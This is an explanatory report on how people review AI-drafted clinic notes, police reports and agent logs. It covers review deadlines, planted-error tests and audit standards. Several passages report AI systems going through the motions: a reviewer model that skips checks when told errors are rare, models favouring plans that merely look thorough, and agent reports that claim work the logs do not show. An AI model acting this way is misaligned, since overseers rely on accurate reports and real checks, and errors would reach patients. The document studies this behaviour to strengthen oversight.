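| Method | Source of truth in the experiment | Nearest equivalent for a clinic visit |
|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | The novel and two people who had read it | The transcript, the physician and the patient |
| AI critiques | The passage and the writer's record of the planted flaw | The transcript, or a record of errors planted on purpose |
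| Sandwiching | An answer key | An account the physician wrote straight after the visit |
| Debate | The story, through certified quotations | Quotations from the transcript, if there is one |

A transcript makes all four methods possible, but an AI critic or debater can't recover from it what the microphone missed, such as which side of his back the man pointed to. Without a recording, every method in the table depends on what the physician and patient remember, so it matters again how soon the review happens.

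### Nine lookups and a complete check

Even when the source is complete and permanent, a reviewer has to consult it. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured how much difference this makes. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed one-page briefs that listed three financial figures for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or two swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

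| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With no lookups, the model was in the position of an outside reviewer and caught no errors. With a single lookup, it picked the line with the error about twice as often as a random choice would have. It may have chosen figures that looked odd. Each percentage comes from only 25 faulty briefs, so the two middle figures are rough.

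Lijo describes the benefit of checking with a formula from search theory:

$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Here *s* is the chance of finding an error after *V* lookups, and *κ* measures how hard errors are to find. The fitted value of *κ* was 3.1 lookups, which gives predicted detection rates of 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups. The formula can never reach 100% because it assumes there are always more places to look, whereas in the experiment nine lookups covered every place.

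When the reviewer could choose how much to check, its effort depended on what Lijo told it about the author of the drafts. The true error rate across 40 briefs was 30%. When the reviewer knew this, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure.

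The instructions partly caused this behaviour. They counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. At a rate of 3%, not checking was sensible, and the reviewer's mistake was to believe the 3% figure. Advice to treat the figure as unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that it was unverified and then checked nothing. Organisations that use AI reviewers would do better to require lookups for important lines than to tell the reviewers to be sceptical.

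The experiment used one AI model and no people, and its errors were all wrong figures. An omission would have been harder, because the reviewer could not have started from a line in the brief. The financial accounts also contained every answer, unlike the record of a live event. If only a share *r* of the errors conflict with something in the record, and a witness handles the rest, the overall detection rate is:

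$$D(V,t)=r\,s(V)+(1-r)\,W(t)$$

*W*(*t*) is the share of the unrecorded errors that the witness catches after a delay *t*. In the back-pain note, the transcript could expose the missing aspirin reaction, the invented denial of chest pain and the halved dose, but not the wrong side, so *r* is 0.75. If a checker catches everything the transcript can expose and the physician catches 80% of the unrecorded errors on the same day, together they catch 95% of all errors. If she waits until she catches only 40%, they catch 85%. These rates are invented, but they show that a recording reduces the number of errors missed because of a late review without bringing it to zero.

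### Do logs make an agent's work readable again?

AI agents may not escape the problem, even though software can log every command they run and every result they get. A programmer who comes back in the morning could then read a record of the whole job.

The reply is partly right. A complete log has an important advantage over a transcript of a clinic visit. If the agent reports running the tests but the log contains no test run, the report is wrong. Unlike a physician, who can't repeat a visit, the programmer can also often repeat the work, for example by running the tests again herself to see whether they pass.

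Length is the most obvious difficulty. Suppose an agent takes 600 steps overnight and the log averages 400 words per step, including output. The full log is 240,000 words, which would take 16 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If one step contains the important mistake and the programmer reads 30 steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Even if she is twice as good as chance at choosing where to look, she has only a 10% chance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also notes that an agent can act faster than a person can review its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no research on how to extend human oversight to such large volumes of output.

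Logs can also leave things out. A log may record the address of a web page but not what the page contained at the time, or it may cut off a long output just before the error message. If the agent starts another program, that program's actions may be logged elsewhere or not at all. Rerunning the job can't always fill these gaps, because the web page may have changed or the agent may have deleted a file it used. A log that separate software records automatically can contradict the agent's report, but a log that the agent writes about its own work is another AI summary and may contain the same mistakes.

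The agent's report needs checking even if the agent can detect its own mistakes. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to detect a flawed answer with their ability to explain the flaw. The results suggested that even large models failed to describe some of the flaws they could detect. The models were reviewing their own answers, much as an agent does when it reports on its work, but these models are now old and their answers were short.

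Most people who give an agent a job also have no answer key to check its report against, since they would hardly need the agent if they already had the finished work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that supervising agents step by step works best in mathematics, where each step has an answer that someone can verify, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers.

Another AI system could read the whole log, which is probably the most practical way to deal with its length. But Lijo's reviewer skipped most of its checks when it believed errors were rare, and the models in *Tampered ML* favoured plans that looked thorough. The programmer could ask for a report that links every claim to the log entry supporting it, and have the AI reviewer open each link. She could then rerun the most important tests and add a few difficult ones of her own, since Wen's student programmers let faulty programs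 through when they relied on simple tests.

As with a linked transcript, the links can't show what the report leaves out. To find omissions, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the agent should have done. The programmer knows some of this because she witnessed the request, though not the work. She may have told a colleague that the agent must not touch the customer database, or assumed it without telling anyone, and no log of the agent's commands will show that. If, before the job starts, she writes down what she wants, what the agent must leave alone and how she will test the result, she can check the report against that list the next morning or a month later.

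## Measuring the advantage and setting a review deadline

A physician who checks a note from memory needs a time limit, unlike a programmer with a written list of requirements, and nobody has measured how long it should be. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have had witnesses and outside reviewers check the same AI summaries at several delays. Fox and colleagues counted the errors in AI scribes' notes but did not measure how many a signing clinician would catch. They call a study of that the obvious next step.

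The closest experiment tested AI-generated police reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report, which was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details impaired their memory. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage both largely reduced the harm, although the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial. Everyone read the accurate summary first, and always a day before the report, so the results can't show what a witness's memory adds or how fast that advantage fades.

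The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when the police encountered him. But this was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text. Chan and colleagues tested witnesses at two delays, but counted false memories instead of errors caught.

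### The missing experiment

Physicians could hold short visits with actors playing patients while an AI scribe drafts a summary of each visit. The researchers would correct each summary against the recording, then plant errors in some. Three people would check each summary: the physician who held the visit, a colleague who has only the summary, and a colleague who also has the transcript. All three would check it at the same time, either right after the visit, that evening, two days later or a week later.

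The researchers should use a different visit to test each delay. If a physician checked the same note immediately and again after a week, the first check could refresh her memory, as an early account did in Dando and Adam's experiment, and the second would then understate how much physicians forget in a week. *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* found no such benefit from early structured questions, but separate visits avoid the problem either way. The researchers should also rotate the scenarios across delays, so that the easiest visit doesn't always come with the shortest delay.

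A flawed summary might contain two omissions, two distortions and one fabrication. About half the summaries should contain no planted errors. These clean summaries show how often people object to correct statements, and they stop reviewers from assuming that every summary is flawed. Reviewers would still see more errors than they expect on an ordinary day, so the experiment would probably overstate how many they catch in practice.

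Clean summaries are hard to make. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 98 reference notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note differed from its transcript on at least one material point, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such discrepancies per note. Researchers who used a physician's own note as the clean version would therefore count some justified objections as false alarms.

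Planting an omission also takes care, because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. In the same study, 32% of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or because the note no longer read naturally. If someone deletes the aspirin reaction from the allergy list but leaves it in the patient's history, a reviewer who doesn't object may have seen it in the history.

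Planting five errors in one summary saves time but creates another risk, since an obvious error might distract people from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, using scientific papers with four planted errors each. The reviewers detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was clear, but the uncertainty range was from a drop of 11.8 points to a gain of 1.2. The test couldn't show whether having several errors instead of one affects detection, because every paper had four. A small comparison group with one error per summary would test that for human reviewers.

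### Keeping planted errors out of real records

The safest approach is to use simulated visits on a system with no connection to patients' records, so that nobody can prescribe from a note with a planted dose. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends this kind of secure, isolated environment for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages.

A hospital or police department may also want to test reviewers during normal work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests inserting the kinds of errors AI tends to make and monitoring whether officers correct them.

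Such errors need stronger safeguards than Axon's flying squirrels, because a missed one looks like part of the record. The software should keep the original draft, label every planted change, and block filing, printing and sending until it has restored the original text, even if the reviewer has already signed.

Even software that always restores the correct text doesn't restore the reviewer's memory, which is a good reason not to plant false doses or drug reactions in real patients' notes. The hospital can test those errors in simulated visits and use less dangerous ones, such as a wrong start date for a minor symptom, in real notes.

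### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose witnesses catch 50% of planted errors immediately and 35% after a week. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. These two choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of errors in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.35\times0.65)}{(0.50-0.35)^2}\approx 167$$

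This assumes that every detection is independent. In practice, a careful physician will tend to catch several errors in a summary and a careless one will miss several, so five errors checked by one person give less information than five checked by different people. If the correlation between errors checked by the same person is 0.1, the number rises to:

$$167\times[1+(5-1)\times0.1]\approx 234$$

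At five errors each, that takes 47 reviewers per group. Three kinds of reviewer and four delays make 12 groups, but each delay has its own visit, so the same 47 reviewers of each kind can take part at all four, and the whole experiment would need 141 people. Comparing each person's results across delays would probably reduce that number somewhat.

Forty-seven people per group are enough only to test whether witnesses catch fewer errors after a week. Measuring how the witness advantage changes also requires the outside reviewers' catch rates, which add uncertainty. If outside reviewers catch 20% of the errors at both delays, the experiment needs nearly 80 people per group. A separate result for omissions needs about 92 per group, because each summary contains only two omissions.

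Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people, and the seizure study suggests that the effect could be smaller. Its witnesses correctly reported about two thirds of a seizure's features immediately, 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven weeks. An earlier study by the same group, of an epileptic seizure, found a similar decline, from 62% to 54% and then 50%. If error detection fell from 50% to 42%, about as much as the seizure witnesses' recall fell in two weeks, the experiment would need about 170 reviewers per group. With 47 per group, it would probably find no significant difference.

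But the seizure witnesses had one striking event to remember and no draft to mislead them. In an experiment described earlier, people who answered questions about a filmed crime lost 18 percentage points of accuracy in a week. A 15-point drop is therefore a reasonable figure for planning, but it is only a guess.

### How the counting standard changes the answer

An advantage of planting errors is that researchers know exactly how many there are. A hospital that audits ordinary notes has to decide what counts as an error, and the census by Fox and colleagues shows how much the error count depends on that decision.

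Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies, one of which had done the searching, then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings survived, spread over 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

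The researchers then took 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, and changed only the instruction to the stricter reviewer. When they told it to reject anything it could defensibly reject, it upheld 9.3%. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note was filed, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

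Neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 important findings that the strict process had rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the strict standard misses things clinicians care about. But the clinicians accepted almost everything they saw, including 32 of the 33 findings that had passed the strict process, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

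The standard also affects some kinds of error more than others. The strict process upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and other measured values, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A wrong number is easy to prove, but someone can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note. If witnesses are especially good at noticing missing remarks, a strict audit will hide part of their advantage.

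Even in an experiment with planted errors, the number of false alarms also depends on the scoring standard. Suppose the physician flags six lines that contain no planted error. An auditor using the lenient standard, which found an average of 8.9 errors per note, might accept all six as real. Under the full strict process, which found 1.2, most would be false alarms. This would lower the witness's score most, because an auditor with only the transcript can't confirm an objection about, say, which side the man pointed to. The researchers should therefore film the simulated visits, settle the scoring rules in advance, and use scorers who don't know who reviewed each note or when.

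To find out whether a new deadline has improved its notes, a hospital has to run the same audit before and after the change, with enough notes in each. With the 115 notes in the smaller sample, the uncertainty around the 27.8% ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of that size can't distinguish two products ten points apart, so it couldn't reliably distinguish two deadlines whose results differ by ten points either.

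### From a detection rate to a deadline

Detection rates matter for a deadline because they determine how many errors remain in the notes. The following example uses 100 notes, about a week's work for a physician who sees 21 patients a day. Its assumptions are:

- Each draft contains 2.9 errors, the average in Biro's audit, which makes 290 errors in all.
- The physician catches 50% of them immediately and 35% after a week, with even steps in between. These rates are invented.
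- About 7% of errors are serious, as in the audit by Draper and colleagues, and she catches serious errors at the same rate as others.
- Checking a note before the next patient costs one minute more than checking it that evening, because of the interruption. This is also invented.

| When she checks | Errors caught | Errors left in 100 notes | Extra errors compared with checking immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
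| Immediately | 50% | 145 | 0 |
| Same evening | 45% | 160 | 15 |
| Two days later | 40% | 174 | 29 |
| One week later | 35% | 189 | 44 |

The physician who waits a week leaves 44 more errors than one who checks immediately, about three of them serious. Reviewing the notes the same evening instead would let her catch 29 of those 44. This need not take more time in total, because she has to read the notes anyway. Kashiouris and colleagues found something similar in emergency departments, where clinicians finished AI-drafted notes earlier because they started sooner, not because they edited faster.

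Moving the reviews from the evening to the gap between patients would remove the other 15 errors, including about one serious one, but would take 100 minutes of the physician's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the clinic. It is reasonable to spend that long preventing a serious medication error, but she might be able to see several more patients in the same time. Between patients, she could quickly check for omissions and leave the rest of the review until evening, which would keep some of the benefit and take less time out of the clinic day.

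The check could take much longer than a minute. Editing an AI draft averaged 55 seconds in the orthopaedic office described in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, but O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which it took 4.5 minutes. For 21 patients, the total would be 19 minutes at the first rate and more than an hour and a half at the second. Physicians will rush if the clinic doesn't schedule this time. If rushing lowers detection by five percentage points, an immediate check catches no more errors than an evening one.

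The number of extra errors also depends on the counting standard. With 1.2 errors per note, as under the strict process, a week's delay leaves 18 extra errors instead of 44. With 8.9, it leaves about 134. Both figures count some errors more than once, because separate searches could find the same one. A hospital should therefore base its deadline on the errors it most wants to prevent, such as wrong doses and missing allergies, and not on a total that depends on how the auditor counts errors.

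The review deadline also depends on when someone first uses the note. If a pharmacist will fill a prescription from it that afternoon, even a perfect review in the evening comes too late. When other people will act on a note the same day, the physician needs to check it before releasing it, even if her memory fades slowly.

### Signs that a review has become a formality

A deadline ensures only that someone signs the note in time. Hospitals can look for signs that physicians have stopped checking, but each sign also has an innocent explanation:

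| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Many drafts with no edits | The drafts were correct, or the physician edited or rewrote them in another program | Compare drafts with the filed notes, and some of the notes with recordings |
| Very few seconds per note | The visit was short, or the physician read the draft before the timer started | Compare the time from opening to signing with the time needed to read the note |
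| Nobody adds missing facts | The drafts were complete, or the facts are elsewhere in the record | Look for omissions in a sample of notes with transcripts |

The largest set of editing data comes from clinics in Sweden. Sanmark (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analysed the use of one scribe by 1,295 clinicians. Of 376,596 drafts, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits, although the paper also gives the share as about 42%. Follow-up with users suggested that some had accepted these drafts unchanged, some had edited them later in the medical record system, and others had abandoned them and started again. The researchers could not tell how common each was.

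For the notes that clinicians did edit, the median editing time was 93 seconds. It barely changed between a clinician's first two months and later use, which is mildly reassuring, because people who gradually stopped checking would probably spend less time editing. But the timer ran only from the first edit to the last, so it missed any reading before the first edit and included time when the clinician had left the note open to do something else. Editing times were 55% shorter for telephone visits than for in-person visits, and 62% shorter for other remote contacts. These visits may simply produce shorter notes, so a hospital should compare physicians only on similar visits.

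Reading speed gives a more useful minimum review time. The median AI draft in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* contained 168 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A physician who signs such a note five seconds after first opening it can't have read it, but one who takes 40 seconds may still have read it without comparing it with her memory.

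Clinicians in that emergency department added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of none, so they clearly did more than sign. Some of the additions may have been things the scribe heard but left out, but physicians also have to add findings they never said aloud. The lack of deletions could mean that the drafts contained few fabrications, or that the clinicians missed them.

Some organisations can't even count edits. EFF found that it is often impossible to tell the AI's text from the officer's in police reports written with Draft One. A department can use these signs only if it keeps the AI's first draft.

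The signs also become less reliable once people know managers are watching them. The Swedish scribe has a mandatory review period before a clinician can transfer a note, and site managers can monitor edit rates. But a clinician can do something else during the review period, or change a comma so that the note counts as edited. A check that uses planted errors is harder to pass without reading the note, because the reviewer has to find them.

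Even planted errors are a poor measure of one person unless there are many of them. A physician who normally catches 35% of errors has a 12% chance of missing all five in a test, so among 47 such physicians, five or six would probably miss all five by chance. A hospital can use a small test to judge its review process, but it would need many more planted errors, spread over several weeks, to conclude fairly that a particular physician had stopped checking.
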